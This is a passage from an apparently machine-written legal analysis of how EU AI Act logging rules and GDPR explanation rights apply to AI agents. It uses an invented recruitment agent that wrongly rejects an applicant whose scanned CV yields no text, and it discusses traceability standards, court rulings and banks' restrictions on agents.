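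In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, adopted exceptional measures to speed up their AI standards (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Nannini and colleagues report a target of late 2026, but the catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft of prEN 18229-1, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. Publication then would leave providers about six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

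The European draft supports the view that the law requires fairly limited records. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent's logs could meet this standard without giving a reason for any decision.

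The draft also has providers decide how much traceability their system needs, based on the hazardous situations they have identified. If the possible harm is irreversible, they must keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed, which may take much longer than six months. "Harm" includes interference with fundamental rights, so a discriminatory refusal could qualify. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, which would cover a text-extraction program that returns no text.

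ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard circulated for comment in November 2025, lists possible sources for a log, including messages between users and the system, messages between the system and its components, and the use of stored or outside data. Together these would cover nearly everything an agent does. But the draft makes these sources optional, requires providers to choose which events to log according to risk, and prescribes no fixed structure for the logging software. Providers must explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation, so a regulator could at least challenge a poor choice.

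Some of the draft's triggers for logging fit agents well, including user requests, unusual inputs, changes in a model's behaviour over time and human interventions. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German technology association VDE, summarises the required content. Error records, for example, must show the failed operation, any retries and any fallback. The blank CV might not produce an error record, because the extraction program finished normally and reported no error. Whether it is logged at all could depend on someone having thought to treat an empty page as an unusual input.

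According to ISO/IEC's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. An agent's log is therefore most likely to omit something important during the agent's first months in use.

### One applicant's log

The log below is invented and covers the applicant with the scanned CV, called applicant 52. It contains what an outsider would need to reconstruct the decision to refuse her. The last column applies the wording of Article 12, which no authority can enforce against such a system before December 2027.

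| Time | Log entry | Does the Act require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | Run starts, with the version numbers of the agent and its language model | Clearly. Without them, nobody could tell whether the system had changed. |
| 09:00:03 | Recruiter's instruction: shortlist five of 80 applicants, invite them and refuse the rest | Arguably. It shows whether the employer used the agent for its intended purpose. |
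| 09:00:41 | Database returns applicant 52's CV, a scanned image | Arguably. It is an input, but the Act lists required inputs only for biometric identification. |
| 09:00:44 | Text extraction returns 0 characters and no error | Arguably. It depends on whether unreadable files count as a risk. |
| 09:01:10 | Full prompt sent to the model: the advertisement and an empty CV | Arguably. It helps with monitoring, but a provider could say the two entries above are enough. |
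| 09:01:12 | Model's chain of thought about applicant 52 | No express requirement. |
| 09:01:14 | Model's note: "no licence found" | Arguably. It is an intermediate result that affects the ranking. |
| 09:03:30 | Applicant 52 ranked 78th of 80 | Clearly. The employer cannot monitor a ranking system without its rankings. |
| 09:05:10 | Refusal sent to applicant 52, with no human approval | Clearly for the refusal, arguably for the missing approval. |
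| — | Model settings and random seed, for rerunning the step | No express requirement. |

If the provider keeps only the entries marked "clearly", the stranger learns that an unmodified agent ranked an applicant 78th and refused her, which looks like an ordinary rejection. The log would probably help an inspector check that the employer was using the right version for the right purpose, but it would be useless for finding the mistake.

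Once the extraction result and the model's note are added, the stranger can see that the agent found no licence in a document with no text. These two entries take little storage and reveal very little about the applicant, so they would hardly conflict with data minimisation, the rule against collecting more personal data than necessary. But the Act requires them only on a generous reading, or if the provider's own risk assessment has already identified unreadable CVs as a danger.

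The example partly supports the view, because the provider could add every entry in the table without changing how the model ranks anyone. It also suggests that the law may affect records less than the view's supporters expect, since a sparse log might be lawful.

### A complete record with an unknown cause

Even with all ten entries, no one can prove from the log that the empty page caused the low ranking. The database might have sent the applicant's address with the blank CV, and the model might have ranked her low because she lived far from the warehouse.

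Rerunning the step with a readable CV could help settle the question, but only with the same model. Articles 19 and 26(6) require companies to keep logs, not old models, and the vendor may have withdrawn the version that ranked the applicant by the time she complains. The cause might then never be known, even though the record is complete.

Kroll's broader idea of traceability helps a little here, because the provider's test results might show how the agent usually treats blank files, though they would be evidence about the system in general and not about a particular decision. Article 12, as worded, does not require an explanation of what caused each decision. If the law did require one, better logging alone would not satisfy it, and developers would have to change the component that makes the decisions.

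A good log can also require changes outside the logging software. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. They argue that each consequential action should be traceable to a person, within the limits of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three from start to finish.

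It can be difficult to record who took an action, because the person who requests a task, the agent that chooses an action, the software that holds the passwords and the service that receives the request may all be separate. If the agent sends rejections through the recruiter's ordinary email account, the email service's record will look the same whether the recruiter or the agent wrote them. To record the difference, the developer must give the agent its own identity and check its authority at each tool call. These steps change the agent's structure to improve its records, without changing the language model.

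### When behaviour drifts

Agents whose behaviour changes after release pose the most serious challenge to the view. If Nannini and colleagues are right that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently comply with the Act, the Act's logging rule limits how developers build agents, not just what agents record.

The argument depends on the Act's definition of a substantial modification. The Act allows a system to change in ways that the provider planned for in the initial conformity assessment, which the system must pass before it goes on sale. A change that the provider did not plan for is a substantial modification if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 12 requires logs that help identify situations that may lead to such a modification. If an agent's behaviour can shift without leaving a usable trace, its log cannot help identify these situations,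 and the provider cannot show that the agent on the market is still the one that passed the assessment.

Suppose the recruitment agent keeps notes between tasks. A manager rejects several shortlisted candidates who live far away, and the agent records that this employer prefers local people. The next month's rankings change, although nobody has changed the code or the model. The parties may dispute whether the provider foresaw this kind of learning and who made the modification. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, but the manager here only rejected some candidates.

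Supporters of the record-keeping view can reasonably reply that the drift is untraceable only because nobody logged the note. If the agent records every change to its memory and which notes it read before each ranking, an inspector can find when its behaviour shifted. On this reading, the conclusion of Nannini and colleagues is a reason to keep better records, and agents with well-logged memories could comply.

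The reply works less well for an agent that learns by updating the model itself. A log can record when each update happened and which data went into it, but not how the update changed the rankings. The provider would have to test the agent repeatedly on a fixed set of CVs, or freeze the model between assessments. Article 15 separately requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into future operations. The Act therefore does affect how these agents make decisions, mainly by limiting how they may change.

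Nannini and colleagues based their conclusion about drift mostly on the text of the Act, partly because the working drafts of most of the standards were confidential. CEN's later draft partly supports their conclusion, since it has a separate heading for events that indicate potential substantial modifications. They also cite a report by the Future Society, a think tank, which predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". If that proves correct, a provider could follow the logging standard and still have to argue with a regulator over whether its agent had drifted.

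## The view that explanation duties produce paperwork and avoidance

The two views described so far assume that companies respond to an explanation duty by changing the agent, even if only its log. Sceptics expect most companies to respond instead with a document, a contract clause or a reviewer's signature, and some to keep agents away from the decisions the law covers. They doubt that explanations help the people who receive them, and point to several ways to satisfy or avoid the duty that cost less than redesigning an agent.

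### Rights that few people can use

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some rights to information about automated decisions. *Slave to the Algorithm?* (Edwards and Veale, 2017) compares these rights with online consent. Users tick a box under a privacy policy that they can't negotiate and rarely read. The box is supposed to give them control over their data, but in practice it mostly legitimizes the company's data collection.

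Edwards and Veale fear a similar "transparency fallacy" with explanations. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to obtain an explanation, interpret it and act on it, and even someone who has all three may not find the explanation meaningful. The applicant with the scanned CV would have to ask for reasons, suspect that "no licence found" meant an unreadable file, and get the employer to reopen the decision. If hardly anyone manages this, an employer can answer every request and still have little reason to fix the agent.

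Explanations to individuals can also miss harm to groups. Edwards and Veale discuss a 2013 study in which Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 racially associated names and examined the advertisements Google delivered. On one of the two websites she studied, a name associated with Black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. A person who saw one such advertisement could not have detected the pattern. If her right to an explanation depended on the system having used her race, she would first have to know which data it had used, which is what she wanted explained.

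A follow-up paper, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2017), accepts that companies can provide meaningful information about a system's logic more easily than many people think, but argues that this makes the illusion of a remedy worse. The argument is weaker when the explanation is owed to a regulator or an opposing lawyer, who may have the time and expertise that a rejected applicant lacks.

### Explanations chosen by an interested party

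Even if people used the explanations they received, the company would still have written them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al.) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank refusing a loan to someone who may contest the refusal. The bank benefits from an explanation that nobody can challenge, and post-hoc methods let it choose one without lying.

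A bank can choose among explanations because there is no single correct measure of how much each input contributed to a complicated model's output. SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group, while LIME measures how the output changes when the applicant's data changes slightly. Bordt and colleagues ran four methods on the same prediction about the same person. SHAP gave a large weight to the first of 12 inputs, but DiCE gave the most weight to the ninth. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant, so a bank could pick whichever was least awkward.

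A company can also influence its explanations earlier, when it chooses a model. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions but could have different explanations for a prediction they shared. Explanations also depend on the choice of reference group, and in one constructed example, changing the group moved almost all the weight from one input to another.

A regulator could check whether the explanations match the system, but only by submitting test cases to it. Bordt and colleagues argue that a regulator with that much access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example for discrimination.

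These experiments used single predictions from tables of data, so they don't measure how much freedom an agent's owner has. A trace limits that freedom somewhat, because other companies' records may contradict an invented tool call. But a long run gives the owner more steps to choose from. The employer could truthfully tell the applicant that the agent found no licence and leave out the empty page.

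### How full explanations could harm customers

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, argue that customers could lose out even if every explanation were honest. In their economic model, two firms sell a product that relies on AI, such as a loan. Leaving out a fixed starting value, a customer's benefit from buying is:

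u = θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

Here *q* is the product's quality, *θ* is how much the customer values quality, and *p* is the price. The level of explanation, *ξ*, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The distance |*x* − *e*| measures how poorly the firm's type of explanation suits the customer, and *t* is how much a poor fit matters. Quality costs the firm *βq²*. Explanations cost nothing and don't affect quality.

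The result depends on the firms setting themselves apart by their explanation methods. Some customers prefer one firm's explanations and will pay more for them. As the law raises *ξ*, explanations suit everyone better, so the firms become more alike and compete harder on price. Customers gain at first, but close to full explanation, the firms can no longer recover what they spent on quality, so they leave the market and customers get no product.

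In the model, two firms with different methods and equal quality each earn a profit of t(1 − ξ)/2 − 1/(144β). If *t* and *β* are both 1, profits turn negative only when the law requires more than about 98.6% of a full explanation. If the firms use the same method, the model has no stable outcome above *ξ* = 4/(9βt), which is 44% with these numbers. Mohammadi and colleagues treat this as a harm too, although a model with no stable outcome doesn't predict what would happen to customers.

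The model assumes that explanations are free, which favors regulation because it leaves out compliance costs. But with the same numbers, the model also implies that unregulated firms using different methods would volunteer about 97% of a full explanation. If companies behaved like that, there would be little demand for explanation duties. The model also assumes that the recipient is a paying customer who can go elsewhere, whereas a job applicant neither buys nor chooses the employer's agent. Mohammadi and colleagues find that mandatory explanation generally leaves society at least as well off as optional explanation. Their model therefore supports the case against requiring full explanations but gives little reason to oppose explanation requirements altogether.

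### A reviewer in name only

A company may try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, by adding a human reviewer and leaving the agent unchanged. If a recruiter spends ten minutes approving the 75 refusals in the hiring example, each one gets eight seconds. That is enough time to read a name and a ranking, but hardly enough to investigate a missing licence.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe several ways approval can fail. A large group of agents generates more requests than people can properly review. A reviewer facing pages of context under time pressure may approve requests without really checking them. The agent may also have broken a rule before it reached the approval point, for example by reading a file it shouldn't have opened. Edwards and Veale add that people may struggle as much as machines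 with decisions that depend on many factors, so even a careful reviewer may have no good basis for disagreeing.

Kaptein and colleagues offer no experimental results, and they have a commercial interest in the subject, since at least two of them work for a company in the field. They argue plausibly that many reviews will be weak, but they do not show how often companies add reviewers to escape the law, or whether a court would accept such a review as real human involvement.

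### Logs that a court can demand

A detailed log can help a company's opponents in court. If the log showed that the recruitment agent had misread 200 scanned CVs in the previous year and that nobody had acted, the applicant's lawyer could use it as evidence against the company. A company that expects such claims may prefer to record little or delete logs early, although the presumption of defect in the new Product Liability Directive gives it some reason to keep records.

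A court's demand for AI records can be broad, as a copyright case against OpenAI shows. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over its use of their articles and wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete and those that privacy laws might have required it to delete. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved.

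OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. While the order applied, it kept them in separate storage that only a small legal and security team could access. It then went back to removing them within 30 days. These changes did not affect how ChatGPT produced its answers.

The order did not affect business customers whose agreements with OpenAI provided for no data retention. That exemption gives companies that worry about lawsuits a reason to choose services that keep no data. But the order came from a single copyright dispute and wasn't a standing duty to explain. OpenAI's return to its old practice also doesn't show that the case led it to record less.

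### Keeping and deleting the same data

Besides data minimisation, the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and people can have their data erased in some circumstances. Edwards and Veale list several, including when the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose or the person has withdrawn consent.

An agent's trace may contain a lot of personal data, including CVs, addresses and the model's remarks about people. Once the warehouse job is filled, the employer no longer needs the rejected applicant's CV for recruitment, and the applicant may want it deleted. But she might later need it to prove that the agent misread it. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't resolve this conflict, because data protection law takes precedence.

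The two sets of duties can often coexist. For example, the right to erasure has an exception for legal claims. Deciding how much to keep, and for how long, is harder when nobody has complained yet. The possibility of a lawsuit in three years is a weak reason to store every applicant's CV.

Tamper-evident logs create a further problem because they are designed to expose deletions. A developer can store the personal data separately and put only a reference to it in the log. If the employer then deletes the CV, the log can still show that text extraction returned no characters, which is most of what the applicant needs. The developer has to plan this before the agent runs, so the conflict can influence design, but only the design of storage.

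It is less clear whether she could have the agent's conclusions about her erased, such as "no licence found", because European data protection authorities have treated a system's inferences as belonging to the system, not the person, when interpreting a related right, according to Edwards and Veale.

Sceptics can also argue that data minimisation gives companies a respectable reason to keep poor records. If an employer deletes its traces after a week, outsiders can't easily tell whether it wants to protect the applicants or itself.

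### Losses moved to the customer

A company has less need to explain a loss that someone else must bear. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give their login details to an outside AI agent would bear the resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reports similar warnings from two other banks. Wells Fargo added a section on outside agents to its online banking terms, effective 24 November. Colliander (2026) explains in *Bankerna* that customers are responsible for what their agents do in the account, including their mistakes.

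If such terms are enforceable, a bank may need to prove only that the customer gave the agent access, without finding out why the agent sent the money. The customer would have to ask the agent's developer, who never agreed to the bank's terms.

European law limits this strategy for some kinds of loss. ActuIA explains that the Product Liability Directive makes a company that develops an agent, or sells it under its own brand, liable for injuries, psychological harm and the destruction of non-professional data caused by a defect. The company can't use a contract clause to avoid this liability to the victim. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, which are the kind a payment agent is most likely to cause.

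The American terms may not survive either. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks are unfairly placing responsibility on customers. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents' transactions to test the limits of consumer protection law.

### Products withheld

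Banks have also restricted what agents can do. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), four of the biggest American banks share the position that outside agents may see account information but not move money by themselves. Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026) reports that Bank of America said it would keep its limits while it worked out who is liable for payments that an agent authorises. JPMorgan's payments business has held back from purchases made by agents, and American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce* describes unsettled liability as one of the problems the industry must solve first.

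This is good evidence that uncertain liability can delay a product, but the banks had other motives too. In *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, Hong (2026) reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, cited the security risk from "rogue agents". Albu reports that banks also told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Banks would have reason to resist that even if liability law were clear. None of these reports attributes the restrictions to a duty to explain an agent's decisions.

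### Replies from those who expect design effects

Some of the same evidence also supports the view that the law will change how agents are designed. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and it is working with agent providers to prevent cases where customers can't trace funds that an agent has moved. These demands resemble the confirmation gates and logs in Yao's proposed standard of care. The bank's restrictions may therefore encourage developers to build agents that are easier to supervise.

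There are already signs of such designs. Hong reports that Meta and the company Sierra are developing Poppy, a protocol that covers how a personal agent identifies itself and gets the customer's permission. In August 2026, the German bank Scalable Capital let customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Users had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. However, these features also improve security and make the products easier to sell, so their presence is weak evidence that the law caused them.

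Paperwork can also include demands about design. In a February 2026 letter, *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations*, JPMorgan Chase told its AI suppliers to meet the requirements of new AI laws, including those that "may affect system design or output". Suppliers may have to change their products to keep such a large customer, although the letter doesn't show that any have done so.

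The sceptics also accept that explanation duties can affect design. Bordt and colleagues argue that a strong duty to explain high-risk systems would rule out black boxes and force companies to use simple interpretable models. They know of no research on whether an interested party could also manipulate those models' explanations. Edwards and Veale want the law to rely less on individual rights and more on impact assessments, privacy built into the design, and outside bodies that review whole systems. Mohammadi and colleagues report that the duty to give refused borrowers reason codes (standard phrases naming the factors that counted against them) pushed some credit bureaus to work on more explainable models.

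These replies suggest that a weak duty to explain may produce paperwork, while a demanding one would lead companies to change the system. But a demanding duty also gives companies more reason to withhold the product, so stronger rules won't necessarily lead to better agents.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to four points:

- **What the law requires.** If a general description of the system is enough, a company can comply with a document. If people can demand the factors that decided their own case, the company needs at least a good trace and perhaps a different model.
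- **Whether liability rewards recording.** Supporters of the first two views expect companies without logs to lose cases they could have won. Sceptics expect logs to help the other side more often.
- **Whether reason-giving rules have changed systems before.** If the American duty to give reasons for refusing credit led lenders to choose simpler models, agents might follow. If lenders only attached reason codes to models they would have used anyway, the sceptics have the better precedent.
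- **Whether an agent's stated reasons are evidence.** If a model's chain of thought reliably names what drove its actions, developers can meet many explanation duties by storing it. If it doesn't, the stored text is only more paperwork, and a faithful explanation would require changes to the agent itself.

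## How much explanation European law requires for a decision

The GDPR is the main European source of duties to explain automated decisions about people. The two Articles that matter most here bind the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about the decisions' significance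 and expected consequences.

The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, but in neither Article. The recital also gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of a decision covered by Article 22. The recruitment agent that sends 75 refusals by itself is very close to that example.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR let people demand only general information about how a system works. The right to an explanation appears in a recital, which is part of the preamble and isn't binding. Legislators had considered putting it in Article 22 but left it in the recital. Wachter and colleagues also pointed to Articles 13 and 14, which require companies to tell people about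 the logic involved in automated decisions around the time they collect the data. No decision exists at that point, so the information can only be general. Article 15 uses the same words, so they concluded that it means the same thing.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, also in 2017, that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining a system was separate from explaining its decisions. Someone who knows how a points table works and knows their own data can calculate their own result.

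That last argument is weaker for an agent, whose steps can vary from run to run. The applicant with the scanned CV would not learn from a general description of the recruitment agent that text extraction had failed on her file. If Wachter and colleagues were right, the employer could comply with the law without telling her about the failure.

### When a score or a reviewer's approval counts as the decision

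The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to decide what counts as an automated decision, which it did in SCHUFA (C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that the lender had taken the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. The CJEU held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, the applicant could get no explanation, because the bureau would not have to give one and the lender would be unable to.

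A hiring platform that scores candidates from its own database could be in SCHUFA's position if employers nearly always follow its rankings. A software vendor that only processes CVs on an employer's instructions is usually not the controller, so the employer would owe the explanation and have to get the facts from the vendor.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown the staff's involvement to be much more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as automated decisions. It also ordered the companies to give drivers information about other automated decisions affecting their work, and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to refuse.

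These rulings make it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by adding a human reviewer, which the sceptics expect them to do. An employer that relies on a confirmation gate needs evidence that the reviewer had the information, time and authority to disagree. If a recruiter approved 75 refusals in ten minutes, the log of those approvals would probably help a rejected applicant more than the employer.

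### The refused phone contract

The most detailed ruling on what explanation people can demand is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) (C-203/22). A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed trade secrecy excused it from saying more.

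In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already complied, although the company had told CK nothing new. She was still trying to enforce the ruling when the CJEU gave its judgment more than five years later.

In the enforcement case, the Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that CK should receive at least:

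- the personal data used to assess her;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its answer. She had reason to be suspicious, because the score the company had disclosed to her indicated very good credit, yet the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

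The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach that result. The judges reasoned mainly from the purpose of the right, since people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The CJEU therefore agreed with Selbst and Powles on the central question.

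The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The person must be able to tell which of their personal data the company used, and the company must explain the decision even if its system is complicated. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, and it cited official guidelines under which companies don't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

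An employer therefore cannot satisfy the rejected applicant by sending her the agent's complete trace, since that is a detailed description of every step. The word "actually" also means that a fluent account the model writes afterwards is acceptable only if it matches what happened. The standard is close to a faithful, plain-language explanation of one person's case, but the CJEU did not say how a company should establish the real factors when a language model made the assessment.

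The judges also considered the mismatch between CK's two results. If Dun & Bradstreet had not given her the profile behind the refusal, she could demand it under her ordinary right to see her own data. The company would also have to explain why that profile differed from the score it had disclosed. By the same reasoning, the warehouse applicant could ask for the agent's note "no licence found". Because she has held a licence for ten years, she would know from that note alone that something had gone wrong.

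### Showing how different data would change the result

The CJEU told the Vienna court that it could accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed such counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) to help people understand and contest decisions without revealing how the model works.

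The CJEU offered counterfactuals as one option for explaining profiling of the kind CK had faced, but did not require them or say that they always suffice. It left the Vienna court to judge whether one would be clear enough. It also didn't say which change a company should report, so companies can pick the least awkward one, as Bordt and colleagues warned.

In the hiring example, the employer might tell the applicant, "You would have been shortlisted if your file had shown a forklift licence." This could accurately describe how the agent behaves, but it would mislead her because her file did show one. A useful counterfactual would change the text the model received, not the facts about her: "You would have been shortlisted if the agent had received a readable copy of the same CV." The employer can say this only if it knows that text extraction failed and can rerun the agent reliably.

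### Trade secrets and other people's data

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling requires it to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled this out because a country cannot decide in advance how those interests will be balanced.

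A recruitment agent's ranking instructions might well be a trade secret, but the employer must still be able to show them to a judge. If the vendor overwrites them with each update, the employer may have nothing to hand over.

Applicant 52's rank of 78th out of 80 also depended partly on what the other 79 CVs contained. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses that the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for Austria's social affairs ministry, says companies can disclose other people's data only in aggregated or statistical form. The employer could tell her, for instance, that all five shortlisted applicants had a licence on file.

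### Decisions that a person takes with an AI system's help

Article 86 of the AI Act can require a deployer to explain a decision that falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a person made it. The duty covers decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

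According to the manual, the system's output must be relevant to the decision and play more than a subordinate role, but it does not have to determine the outcome. A recruiter who studies the agent's shortlist and then makes their own choice would still have to explain the agent's part in it. The manual also notes that some listed systems are not high-risk because they only do narrow or preparatory work. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, and an agent ranking job applicants almost certainly does so.

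Under its third paragraph, Article 86 of the AI Act is only a fallback. The European consumer organisation BEUC takes this to mean that the article does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center considers the relationship between the two rights unsettled and advises companies to answer under both laws if in doubt. The SCHUFA ruling brought some decisions with human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR, which leaves less for Article 86 to cover. Article 86 most clearly applies to decisions in which a person really did weigh the system's output.

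The manual recommends that the explanation include the main reasons for the decision, the data about the affected person, the influence of each criterion, roughly how the system works, and whether the system's contribution was low, medium or high. The manual also recommends stating whether a human could have corrected the system's output and whether they did. The Act sets no deadline for the explanation, so the manual uses the GDPR's one-month deadline.

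It also includes a template letter. Much as the sceptics predict, an employer could fill in part of the letter without changing its agent. But the employer would need some way to find out how each criterion influenced the decision, and what a reviewer corrected, before it could describe them truthfully.

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) asks for more, arguing that the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard carries over to Article 86 because both rights exist to help people use their other rights. Under the AI Act, these include the right to complain to a regulator, so BEUC wants explanations to reveal possible breaches, such as biased data or a lack of effective human oversight. It also wants the European Commission to issue guidelines that encourage companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request.

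The CJEU's interpretation of the GDPR right could plausibly carry over to Article 86 of the AI Act, since the court reasoned from the right's purpose. A duty to reveal breaches is harder to find in Article 86, which mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A deployer may not even know what data the provider used or how it tested the system.

Enforcement is also weaker under Article 86. According to the manual, breaching it carries no direct fine, while breaches of Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Even GDPR rights can be hard to use. The manual cites several studies in which organisations often ignored people's requests for information or gave answers that did not comply with the law.

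### Whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the European Commission's updated text shows no change to it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* both say that the amendment did not change other starting dates, though neither discusses Article 86. On this reading, people have been able to use Article 86 since 2 August 2026.

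There is also a practical argument for the earlier date. The postponement was partly due to late technical standards, which an employer doesn't need in order to explain why it rejected someone.

But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies the uses listed in Annex III as high-risk, has been postponed, so an employer could argue that its agent is not yet high-risk in law. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the provisions that define the legal framework for high-risk systems as postponed, which fits this argument. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which the amendment did not postpone.

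A bigger obstacle is the exemption for systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin. The amended Article 111(2) exempts "operators" of these systems, which the Act defines to include deployers, so it could cover any employer whose agent is in use before December 2027. Read literally, the exemption would block nearly every Article 86 request made before then. It would also protect private employers that kept using an unchanged agent afterwards.

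The amendment's preamble explains the exemption mainly in terms of providers' duties, so the applicant could argue that legislators did not mean to remove her right to an explanation. The texts don't settle the question. Article 86 appears to be formally in force, but someone who relied on it before December 2027 could easily lose. If the decision was fully automated, or the human review was only symbolic, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

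### Proposed changes to Article 22

The GDPR rules may change too. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would make full automation easier but would not repeal the right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h).

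EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October 2026. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February, after which it will negotiate with the Council. The current wording of Article 22 applies in the meantime.

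### What an agent would have to report

The table below lists facts that an employer might need about one applicant under these rules. No court has applied the rules to an agent like this one, so the middle column gives the most likely legal basis. The agent designs in the last column are common ones.

| Fact about the applicant's case | Likely legal basis | Design that could not supply it |
|---|---|---|
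| Which of her data the model received, including the empty page | GDPR Article 15(1)(h), *Dun & Bradstreet* | An agent that assembles a prompt from several sources and then discards it |
| What the agent concluded about her, such as "no licence found" | The GDPR right to see one's own data | Several agents that pass summaries to each other and keep only the final ranking |
| Which criteria the agent actually applied to her, and how | GDPR Article 15(1)(h), *Dun & Bradstreet* | A language model that ranks all 80 CVs after an instruction to "find the best five" |
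| What lay behind a score from an outside service | SCHUFA, *Dun & Bradstreet* | An agent whose scoring tool returns only a number |
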